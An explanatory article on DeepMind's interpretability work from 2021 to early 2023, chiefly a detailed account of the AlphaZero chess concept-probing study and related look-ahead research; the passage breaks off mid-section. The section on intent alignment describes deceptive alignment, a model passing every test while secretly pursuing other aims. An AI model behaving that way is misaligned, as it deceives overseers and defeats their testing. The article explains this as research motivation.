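# DeepMind's interpretability research and how it became safety work, 2021 to early 2023

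## What did interpretability mean at DeepMind, and who worked on it?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them until the program performs well. Engineers can therefore end up with a program that plays chess or writes prose without knowing how it does so.

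DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, published several interpretability studies between 2021 and early 2023. In one of them, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. By March 2023, DeepMind's alignment team, which worked on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, counted the study of models' internal reasoning among its biggest bets. Whether DeepMind's interpretability studies were safety work from the start or became so later depends on what kind of interpretability each study did, and on who at DeepMind did it and why.

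### Layers, activations and checkpoints

AlphaZero's network processes a chess position in layers. The position enters as a stack of 8-by-8 grids of numbers. One grid, for example, has a 1 wherever the side to move has a bishop and a 0 everywhere else. The first layer multiplies and adds these numbers, sets any negative results to zero, and passes the new numbers to the second layer, which does the same kind of calculation. The network that McGrath and colleagues studied has twenty such layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for each square of the board. Two short final stages then turn the last layer's activations into a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end.

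None of the 16,384 activations is labeled with a concept such as "bishop pair". If the network represents the bishop pair at all, it may do so in one activation or in a pattern spread over hundreds.

The activations also depend on how far training has gone. AlphaZero's parameters start out random, and in the chess study, training changed them in a million small steps. The system saved a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps. The same position produces different activations in early and late checkpoints, so researchers with these checkpoints can study when something appeared in the network as well as at which layer.

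### Linear probes

A researcher can test whether a layer's activations carry information about the bishop pair by training a second, much simpler model to predict the bishop pair from them. Alain and Bengio proposed this as a general tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared these simpler models, called probes, to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network without changing it.

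A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose, with invented figures, that a layer had only three activations, and that training the probe produced the weights 1.5, −2 and 0 and the constant −1. For a position with activations 3, 1 and 4 the sum is

1.5 × 3 − 2 × 1 + 0 × 4 − 1 = 1.5.

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, turns this sum into 0.82, so the probe predicts that the side to move probably has both bishops. Activations of 1, 2 and 4 give a sum of −3.5 and a prediction of 0.03. The real probes in the chess study had 16,384 weights each, though training pushed most of them towards zero. For ideas that come in degrees, such as king safety, McGrath and colleagues left out σ and used the sum itself. They called any such idea a concept, meaning a function, written in advance by a person,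 that assigns a number to a chess position.

A concept is linearly readable at a layer if a probe of this kind predicts it well on positions that were not used to train the probe. This requires more than the information being present. The input records where every piece stands, but in endings where each side has one bishop, no weighted sum of the input grids can correctly tell whether the bishops are on opposite colours for all four combinations of square colours. They are on opposite colours if White's is on dark and Black's on light, or the reverse, so any weight that favours a dark-squared white bishop helps in one case and hurts in another. A layer of the network can still compute the answer and store it in an activation, which a probe at that layer can then read.

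Alain and Bengio illustrated the point with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person escape the lion. They also measured the effect in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. A probe on the raw input named the wrong category 99% of the time, compared with 31% for a probe on the last block of layers. Later layers cannot contain information about the image that earlier layers had lost, so the improvement comes from the form of the information.

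Researchers train the probe after the network and for a different task, so a successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not whether the network uses it. Belinkov (2021) counts this among the technique's main limitations in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of its use in language research.

### Two ways to explain the same chess network

Probing of this kind belongs to concept-based interpretability, which explains a network through ideas that people already have. McGrath and colleagues placed most of their work in this category. They distinguished it from work that seeks "the precise algorithms implemented at each layer", which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe concept-based work as top-down, since the researcher starts with a concept and looks for it, and mechanistic work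 as bottom-up, since the researcher starts with neurons, layers and connections and tries to establish what causes what.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did both kinds of work on the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar in design to AlphaZero. They wanted to find out whether the network looks ahead to future moves or only responds to familiar patterns on the board. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives mate on h4.

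For one of their results, they used a probe slightly more complex than a linear one. It predicted the best move two turns ahead (here, the rook move) with 92% accuracy from the network's activations before White had moved. Taken alone, this is the kind of result a concept-based study would report, and it shows that the activations contain the later move.

The other results came from tampering with the network. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle, overwrote the activations for one square at one layer with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right first move. Overwriting the square where the later move would land, h4 in the example, had a large effect, equivalent on average at the tenth layer to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Two other squares had large effects for uninteresting reasons,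 and the most sensitive of the remaining 61 mattered, on average, less than a third as much. They then found a component in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square, where the network uses it. In over a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that link, one number among about 1.5 million of its type, did at least as much harm as cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 18%.

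A concept-based researcher could report that the rook move is readable from the network's activations. A mechanistic researcher could report that the network picks the knight move partly because a particular component passes on information about the rook move, and that cutting that connection makes the choice worse. The mechanistic finding also lets researchers ask questions that a probe cannot answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles whose solutions a chess network "forgets", and asks whether the look-ahead machinery broke down or whether it worked normally but something else overrode it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

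This extra detail comes with narrower coverage. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500, selecting hard ones on which look-ahead was especially likely, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. McGrath and colleagues could automate their probes and run them for every concept on their list, at every layer and at many checkpoints. Nobody has managed a comparable survey of a whole network with causal experiments on single components.

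Researchers use the word "mechanistic" less consistently than this contrast suggests. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses. The narrowest requires a claim about causes, a broader technical one covers any exploration of a model's internals, and the other two refer to research communities more than methods. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) follows the narrow use and includes causal explanation in its definition, which excludes concept-based work. Tom McGrath, joint first author of the AlphaZero study, used the word more loosely on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he described mechanistic interpretability as going through a model's internals "layer by layer, piece by piece", in contrast to methods that only relate inputs to outputs.

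If "mechanistic interpretability" is defined broadly, DeepMind was already doing it on AlphaZero in 2021, and its alignment team did more of it. Under a narrower definition, the alignment team took up a different kind of research with a different standard of evidence. The narrower definition is the better guide here, because the broad one would make the work look like a continuous programme just because it all shares a name.

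### Why intent alignment leads inside the model

The alignment team became interested in interpretability because it worried about what AI systems might be trying to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher outside DeepMind, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system has intent alignment when it tries to do what people want it to do. This definition concerns the system's aims rather than its competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user prefers them to oranges is still aligned. Shah and Irving (2022), in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, defined the idea more practically, saying that intent alignment fails when an AI system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes.

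It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model did something knowingly. When a language model, a program trained to produce text, gives a user a false answer, its activations may or may not have represented the truth. The user sees the same sentence either way, but it could be a failure of intent only if the model represented the truth. Good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. A model might pass every test because it pursues what its designers want, or because it pursues something else and passing tests serves that end, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. More tests of the same kind will not distinguish the two, since the model would behave identically in both cases. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously therefore has reason to want evidence from inside the model.

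It is less clear which kind of interpretability would provide that evidence. A probe might show that the truth was linearly readable when the model gave its false answer, but it would not settle whether the model used that information in choosing what to write, because that is a causal question. The problem hardly arises with AlphaZero, which produces only moves and estimates of who will win. A method that works on a chess network might still work on language models, but researchers would need to demonstrate that.

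### The organisations in 2021 and 2022

Calling the AlphaZero paper "DeepMind's chess study" is convenient but slightly misleading, because only four of its eight authors worked at DeepMind. Those four included McGrath, a joint first author, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Three others worked at Google Brain, including the other joint first author, Andrei Kapishnikov. The eighth was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. DeepMind and Google Brain, which was part of Google Research, were Google's two large AI research groups at the time. They remained separate until 20 April 2023, seventeen months after the paper came out, when Google DeepMind (2023) announced that they would join in a single unit under that name.

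The people at DeepMind who worried about intent alignment belonged to a group called Technical AGI Safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.) Shah and Irving, who were hiring for the teams they each led, said that, roughly, the Alignment Team was to come up with approaches to alignment and the Scalable Alignment Team was to make the promising ones work on the strongest models available.

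The two teams therefore worked differently. The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once and used abstract arguments to judge whether a technique could plausibly scale to stronger systems. Shah and Irving acknowledged that this was faster but gave up useful feedback from reality. To start a project, a researcher had to find enough willing collaborators and persuade a manager with an explicit account of how it would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Scalable Alignment Team had fewer projects, most of them on large language models, and concentrated on helping people supervise systems whose errors they might not notice unaided. The hiring post listed interpretability of language models as one of several current Alignment Team projects.

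The two teams have since merged into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which now has a language model interpretability group led by Neel Nanda. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the merged team as Google DeepMind's main group for technical work to reduce existential risk from AI.

The rule about explicit accounts of risk offers one fairly clear test of whether a project began as safety work, but the AlphaZero study is hard to classify by it. McGrath recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that he joined DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and "fell in love with doing interpretability research" there, so at least one of the study's two lead authors came to the subject from within safety. Yet the paper's abstract calls its question one "of both scientific and practical interest", and the introduction justifies the work by the prospect of faithful explanations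 and of learning something new from a program that plays better than any human. McGrath's recollection, which dates from after he left the company, is good evidence of where he worked but much weaker evidence of why DeepMind and Google Brain undertook the study.

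## How did the AlphaZero study search for human chess concepts?

The study needed a network that was very good at something people understand well but had not learned it from people. Researchers had already found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but as McGrath and colleagues pointed out, those networks had trained on data that people produced, and the classifiers had also trained on categories that people chose. AlphaZero's training included no human games or advice about strategy, so if it represents king safety, it did not copy the idea from human players. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program only the rules, and it then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, without losing any.

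Chess was also practical to study because programmers had already written many human chess ideas as computer functions, and researchers could train AlphaZero from scratch several times and compare the results. Doggers reported in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that co-author Nenad Tomašev saw the program as "a Petri dish" for studying whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again.

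### The network without the search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network's input, written z₀, encodes the current position, some of the positions before it, and details such as castling rights. From each of the twenty layers to the next, the activations follow a simple rule:

z_{d+1} = z_d + f(z_d).

Here z_d is the 16,384 activations at layer d, and f is the next layer's calculation. Because each layer adds to the existing activations rather than replacing them, what one layer computes can remain available to later ones. The policy output is the network's set of move probabilities, and the value output is its estimate of the result, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

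The search uses these outputs to choose a move. It simulates many continuations of the game, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, that led to positions with high values, and that it has not yet tried often. AlphaZero then picks its move according to how often the simulations chose each one. Training brings the network's policy output closer to the search's choices and its value output closer to the actual results of the games. In the chess study, each training step used 4,096 positions from AlphaZero's recent games against itself. Every thousand steps, the latest version of the network started playing the new games.

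McGrath and colleagues studied only AlphaZero's network, without the search, and used its policy output directly. The search is a general procedure that programmers wrote, so whatever AlphaZero learned about chess must be in the network. The study therefore describes the network's assessment before any simulation, and the move the network ranks highest is not always the one AlphaZero would play. Training limits this gap by pulling the policy output towards the results of the search.

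### Turning chess ideas into functions

Written as a function c of the network's input, the concept of the bishop pair is

c(z₀) = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

Other concepts take a range of values. The difference in pawn count is a whole number, and mobility, which compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move, is a continuous score.

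Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. It scored a position on features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety, and combined the scores into a total. A total of −1.48, for example, means a big advantage for Black. Each score can serve as a concept, and so can the total. ChessBase, the chess software company whose game archive the study used, explained that AlphaZero's value output has no such component scores. Newer versions of Stockfish use neural networks too, but McGrath and colleagues chose version 8 so that they could relate their results to *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan about AlphaZero's play.

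The researchers also wrote 116 concept functions of their own, most of them more specific. Some test whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the opponent's queen, whether one of its pawns is pinned to its king, and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move.

The general approach came from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), whose first author, Been Kim, also worked on the chess study. To find the concept "striped" in an image network with that method, a person collects photographs of striped objects and some random photographs. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets using the activations at one layer, and its weights give a direction in activation space that represents the concept. In chess, a function can label positions automatically, so nobody has to collect examples by hand. The drawback is that "king safety" in the study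 means Stockfish 8's formula for king safety. If a probe predicts the formula's output badly, the network may still represent the safety of the king in some other way.

### Choosing the positions

McGrath and colleagues picked 100,000 games at random from ChessBase's archive of human games. For every position, they calculated the value of each concept and recorded AlphaZero's activations. They then removed duplicate positions and sampled at random from the rest. For concepts with continuous values, they used 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 for validation and another 30,000 for the final test.

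For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Without this balance, if a side could capture the enemy queen in only 5% of positions, a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 95% of the time. Balancing limited the data for rare concepts, and the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

The researchers sampled positions rather than whole games, so two positions a move apart in the same game could end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. This probably made little difference for continuous concepts, which had on average one training position per game. It could matter more for rare yes-or-no concepts, where a larger share of the suitable positions went into the data. But a probe on an untrained network would benefit from the same overlap, so the overlap alone should not create a difference between trained and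 untrained networks.

### Training a probe

If g(z_d) is a probe's prediction from the activations at layer d and w₁, w₂ and so on are its weights, training looks for the weights that minimise

average of (g(z_d) − c(z₀))² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The average, taken over the training positions, measures how far the predictions are from the true values. The rest is called an L1 penalty, and it increases with the size of the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 0.01. A probe with an average squared error of 0.10 and weights whose sizes add up to 3 has a total of 0.13. Another probe has a smaller error, 0.09, but its weights add up to 8, so its total is 0.17. Training minimizes the total, so it results in the simpler probe. The penalty increases by the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a weight goes to exactly zero if it would reduce the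 error by less than it adds to the penalty.

Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit coincidences in its training positions that do not hold elsewhere. Alain and Bengio had warned that this makes probe measurements meaningless and suggested, among other remedies, using only a random subset of the activations. McGrath and colleagues kept all the activations and used the penalty to select among them. They chose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best predictions on positions left out of training.

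The researchers trained a new probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that they examined.

### Scoring the predictions

For continuous concepts, the score is the coefficient of determination, r², calculated on the test positions:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean).

Suppose the true differences in pawns in four positions are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and a probe predicts −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. The mean of the true values is 0, so their squared differences from it add up to 8, and r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the mean scores 0, and predictions with a larger total squared error than that score below 0.

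For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers counted the share of correct answers and rescaled it so that guessing scores 0:

score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5.

A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8, and one that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

On both scales, a useless probe scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, but the scores in between mean different things. A normalised accuracy of 0.8 means that one answer in ten is wrong, while an r² of 0.8 means that the squared error is a fifth of what it would be if the probe always predicted the mean. A slightly higher score is therefore not a good reason to rank a yes-or-no concept above a continuous one.

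### Three comparisons

A high probe score does not by itself show that the network has learned anything. Belinkov stressed the need for comparisons and controls. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions were in a model's training data, describes the consensus as being that probe accuracy has meaning only relative to a stated control. McGrath and colleagues used three controls.

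One comparison is a probe trained directly on the board input. This matters for concepts such as the difference in the number of pawns. The input has one grid for each side's pawns, so a probe can calculate the difference exactly by giving every square on one grid a weight of 1 and every square on the other a weight of −1. A perfect score at layer 10 would then be no evidence that the network had computed anything useful.

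Another comparison uses the activations of an untrained network, whose parameters are still random. Random layers can help a probe because they mix the inputs in many ways, some of them useful. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. In the chess study, if a probe could read a concept as easily before training as after it, researchers could conclude nothing from that concept about what AlphaZero had learned.

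The last comparison replaces the concept values with random labels, and the probes scored zero on these everywhere. This is reassuring, but the test is not demanding, because if each position has an independent random label, no method can predict the labels of new positions. A score above zero would mainly point to a fault in the procedure. Using linear probes offers some further protection. According to Belinkov's review, complex probes can reach high accuracy by memorising surface patterns, while linear probes tend to do much worse on random labels than on real ones.

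### Making information easier to read

The earlier example of two bishops on opposite colours, which a linear probe cannot detect from the board input, can show numerically how a layer makes a concept easier to detect. Let a be +1 if White's bishop is on a dark square and −1 if it is on a light one, and let b be the same for Black's bishop. Suppose a layer computes two activations, h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a).

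| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Opposite colours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, the best weighted sum of a and b predicts 0.5 every time, which gives an r² of 0. A weighted sum of the new activations, (h₁ + h₂)/2, gives the right answer in every case, so r² rises to 1. The layer's only inputs were a and b, which already determined the answer.

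Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure for this kind of gain. One of their examples is an encrypted message, which in the standard theory of information contains as much as the original but is useless to an ordinary reader until somebody decrypts it. Their measure, predictive V-information, therefore depends on the set V of prediction methods available to the observer:

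I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty the observer can reach when predicting Y from X with a method from V. The penalty is larger when the prediction gave the true value a lower probability. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the observer has no data and must make the same prediction every time. The difference between them measures how much X helps predict Y.

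Suppose V contains only linear predictions, each with a bell curve of fixed width around it to express uncertainty. For a suitable width, the penalty is the squared error plus a constant. With no data, the best prediction is the mean, and the average squared error is the variance of Y. The constants cancel, so the V-information is the variance minus the average squared error of the best linear prediction. This difference equals r² times the variance. In the bishop example, the variance is 0.25, so the layer raises the V-information from 0 to 0.25.

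This means that when r² rises from one layer to another in the chess study, more information about the concept has become available to a linear predictor. The result applies exactly only to the best possible linear prediction, which the study's probes can only approximate because of their penalty and limited data. It also doesn't carry over exactly to yes-or-no concepts, which the researchers scored by accuracy. A low score may only mean that the information is in a form that linear predictors can hardly use, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes.

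### From scores to a what-when-where plot

For each concept, McGrath and colleagues put the scores from all layers and checkpoints into one chart. They called it a what-when-where plot, because it shows what concept the probes predict, when in training it becomes readable and where in the network this happens. A small version with invented scores might look like this:

| Training step | Board input | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
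|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 16,000 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 64,000 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The plot includes two of the three comparisons. The column for the board input stays the same because training doesn't change how the network receives the position, and the row for step 0 comes from the untrained network. In the column for layer 10, the concept became much more readable between steps 16,000 and 64,000. In the bottom row, most of the gain came in the first ten layers, as in many of the real plots. The researchers also made plots for an AlphaZero network that started from different random parameters, so that readers could check whether a pattern depended on one training run.

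Outsiders can follow this procedure but cannot repeat it on the same network. McGrath and colleagues said that sharing AlphaZero's code, parameters or activations was technically infeasible, so others have used different chess networks. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) used large open-source models such as Leela Chess Zero, and *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) used an L1 penalty to find concepts in an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) published code for training small networks by self-play on boards of different sizes and looking for concepts in them. Researchers can use it to follow concepts through training without a large computing budget.

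## What did AlphaZero learn, when, and where in the network?

McGrath and colleagues could read many human chess concepts from the activations of the fully trained AlphaZero. In many of their what-when-where plots, probe scores stay low at every layer until about training step 32,000 of one million. In later checkpoints, the scores rise quickly from layer to layer until they level off at around layer 10.

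Stockfish 8's total score follows this pattern, which is surprising because it combines all of the engine's separate scores, from material to king safety. Probes could barely predict it early in training. Their accuracy began to climb after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Accuracy stopped improving at about 128,000 steps, when most of AlphaZero's training was still to come.

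The plots from the second training run look very similar, so the timing is unlikely to be an accident of one run. It could still depend on the training settings the two runs shared.

The network's design partly explains why concepts take several layers to develop. Each layer combines information only from nearby squares. A bishop on a1 can capture a queen on h8 if the diagonal is clear, but the network needs several layers to combine information from the two corners. Probes on the earliest layers can detect a possible capture only if the attacking piece is close to its target, so scores for checks, queen captures and other threats rise gradually over the first few layers.

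The role of the layers after layer 10 is less clear. McGrath and colleagues suggested that these layers either select moves or compute features not on the list of concepts.

### Concepts that fade or never become readable

For some concepts, the probes' accuracy fell in the later layers. One is Stockfish's imbalance score, which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces and, for example, rewards a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight. Probes could predict it from early layers but not from the last one. In well-trained networks, their accuracy for Stockfish's threats and material scores also peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply.

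In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues gave two possible reasons. The network may use the information in a further calculation and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. In both cases, researchers who looked only at the last layer, a common practice at the time, would have missed the information.

AlphaZero may also have moved away from Stockfish's way of evaluating positions. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations at first matched Stockfish's threats score more closely, then less closely. Sadler and Regan had already argued in *Game Changer*, based on AlphaZero's games, that it treats material imbalance differently from Stockfish 8.

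Even at their best, probes for Stockfish's threats score did fairly badly, but probes for specific threats, such as a possible queen capture, did well. The score depends on which threats exist and how much Stockfish's programmers thought each was worth. AlphaZero's network therefore seems to represent threats, but it may weight them differently from Stockfish or spread them over more activations than a penalised probe can use.

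Probes predicted some concepts poorly at every layer and checkpoint. One was the number of a side's pawns on squares of the same colour as its only bishop, which matters to chess players because those pawns can block the bishop. For a few other concepts, the probes scored close to zero throughout. A disproportionate number of the poorly predicted concepts concerned pawns. The preprint suggests that the probes may be at fault, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. A probe for a pawn concept may need weights for many squares, and the penalty discourages this. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

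The penalty also affected a much simpler concept, the total value of the pieces on each side. Probes could read each side's total everywhere, even from the board input, but the difference between the two totals became readable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. Without a penalty, a probe could have calculated the difference exactly from the input, so training must have produced a representation of it that a probe could read from a limited number of activations.

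### Signs of look-ahead

The study left out AlphaZero's search, so any sign that the activations reflect future moves has to come from the network itself. One of the concepts the researchers probed for is whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were the opponent's turn. The probe's accuracy on this concept rose throughout the network and did not level off at layer 10. To represent this concept, the network must represent something about a move the opponent has not yet made. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network arguably does some one-step planning.

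The researchers found a different kind of evidence in the probes' mistakes. For the probe that predicted Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the fully trained network, they examined the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 of the 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

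The researchers hypothesized that the 12 errors came from a difference between Stockfish's and AlphaZero's searches. When Black's queen has just captured White's queen and White can recapture, White is a queen behind, but recapturing makes the sides level again. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore this because the engine's search automatically continues until such exchanges are over. AlphaZero's simulations can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture.

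The pattern is unlikely to result from selective reporting. According to the preprint, this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the researchers tried, and they did not tune the cutoff. But the sample is only 12 positions, and the errors may arise without much look-ahead. Capturing a queen is usually good for a player, so a probe trained on ordinary positions would learn to raise its prediction whenever the activations indicate that such a capture is available. That would produce the same errors even if the network represented only the immediate capture.

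### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluation?

To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts alone. Their model was

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where c₁, c₂ and so on are concept values, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1, the range of the value output. For each checkpoint they studied, the researchers chose the weights that brought v̂ as close as possible to the network's actual output on 100,000 positions, measured by the average absolute error.

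They first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and only positions where at least one difference was not zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pawn's weight is 0.15 and a knight's is 0.45. If b is 0, a side that is a knight ahead and a pawn behind would get a predicted value of tanh(0.45 − 0.15), or about 0.29. Dividing both weights by the pawn's weight makes a knight worth three pawns, as in the conventional values that beginners learn: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The weights from AlphaZero's network approached these values after 128,000 training steps.

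The researchers then replaced the piece counts with six Stockfish scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The space score counts the safe squares for a side's knights and bishops in the centre of its own half. They divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable.

| Stockfish score | When its weight appears |
|---|---|
| Material, space | Significantly different from zero at 2,000 steps |
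| King safety, threats, mobility | Significant only after 8,000 steps, with large increases from 32,000 |
| Imbalance | Very small weight at 32,000 steps, then quickly back to about zero |

These dates come from the *PNAS* version (2022), which combines three training runs. In the preprint, material starts at 16,000 steps and space emerges late. Both versions place material before king safety, threats and mobility, so that part of the order is better supported than the exact dates or the timing of space. ChessBase added that material became less important later in training as king safety and other subtler concepts became more important. It compared this with people, who first count pieces and later learn to judge other aspects of a position.

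The larger increases at 32,000 steps coincide with the steep rise in probe scores, even though the probes use activations inside the network and the value regression uses only the positions and the network's final output. The results for imbalance also agree, since probes could not read it from the last layer and it had almost no weight in the regression. But the regression can show only which concepts go along with a high evaluation, because the network could reach similar values by a different calculation.

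### First moves in training and in history

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's choice of opening moves with five centuries of human games. They measured how evenly a player's preferences were spread over the possible first moves by their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the moves. If a player always chooses the same move, the entropy is 0 bits. White has 20 legal first moves, so an even spread over all of them gives log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. An entropy of H bits is what an even choice among 2ᴴ moves would give, which makes the figures easier to compare.

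| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after 1,000,000 steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, late 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero started with every first move and narrowed them down during training. In the early human games, by contrast, almost everyone opened with 1. e4, which moves the pawn in front of White's king two squares forward, and other first moves became popular only over the following centuries.

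The researchers did not know why the two histories ran in opposite directions. They noted that the human records mostly show the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its games as a beginner and follows a single strategy as it develops. An untrained network with random parameters also spreads its probabilities almost evenly, so its entropy could hardly have risen. The early human figure is based on only 135 recorded games, compared with about 10,000 per decade for the twentieth century.

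The final levels are hard to compare too. AlphaZero learned from games that included random noise to encourage exploration, so it kept some probability on every first move. The average of 2.86 bits comes from three runs, which ended at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02, so the narrowing did not depend on one run. McGrath and colleagues warned against reading much into AlphaZero's late preference for 1. d4, which moves the queen's pawn two squares, because the training games were quick and partly random.

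Most of the narrowing began suddenly. For the first 25,000 steps, the network's preferences stayed roughly even. It then adopted 1. d4 and 1. e4 within about 30,000 steps, and the main change for 1. e4 took 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training. Black's four most familiar replies to 1. e4 started with 20% of the probability, an even share for four of 20 possible moves, and rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Some choices were temporary. After 1. e4 e5, where Black makes the matching pawn move, the network briefly favoured 2. d4 before settling on the knight move 2. Nf3.

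This happened around the time when many concepts became readable and material and mobility gained weight in the evaluation. The researchers therefore suggested that AlphaZero first learns what the pieces are worth, then quickly acquires basic opening knowledge, and then refines that knowledge over hundreds of thousands of training steps. They compared the sudden change to abrupt improvements others had observed in language models.

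The sequence is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly timing. The preprint rules out one simple explanation for the delay, that AlphaZero was still learning from the completely random games it started with, because those were used up within 250 steps. It also says that the change would start at a different step if AlphaZero updated the network that plays its training games more or less often. The figure of 25,000 steps is therefore specific to this training setup.

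### Two answers to the Ruy Lopez

In the Ruy Lopez, one of the most common chess openings, White brings a bishop to b5 on the third move to attack a black knight. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight. Players long thought the Berlin slightly worse. According to Doggers, it became popular at the top level only after Kramnik used it successfully in the 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov. Today many players consider the two replies equally good.

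The researchers trained AlphaZero four times and looked at each network's preferences after a million steps.

| Training run | Berlin defence (3...Nf6) | 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two runs strongly preferred the Berlin, and the other two strongly preferred 3...a6. No network divided its probability between the two moves, even though they may be about equally good. The preferences appeared early and quickly. At least one run chose the Berlin soon after 100,000 steps, whereas human players doubted the opening for a long time.

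McGrath and colleagues concluded that even the same program can master chess in several ways. The two runs they probed developed concepts in much the same way, but that consistency did not extend to opening moves, on which the four runs split evenly. With only four runs, the split is weak evidence of how often either preference would occur.

### What a world champion saw in the games

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion who took part in the study, examined games between AlphaZero checkpoints before seeing any of the other results. The checkpoints came from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps of a single training run, and each played 100 games against the next.

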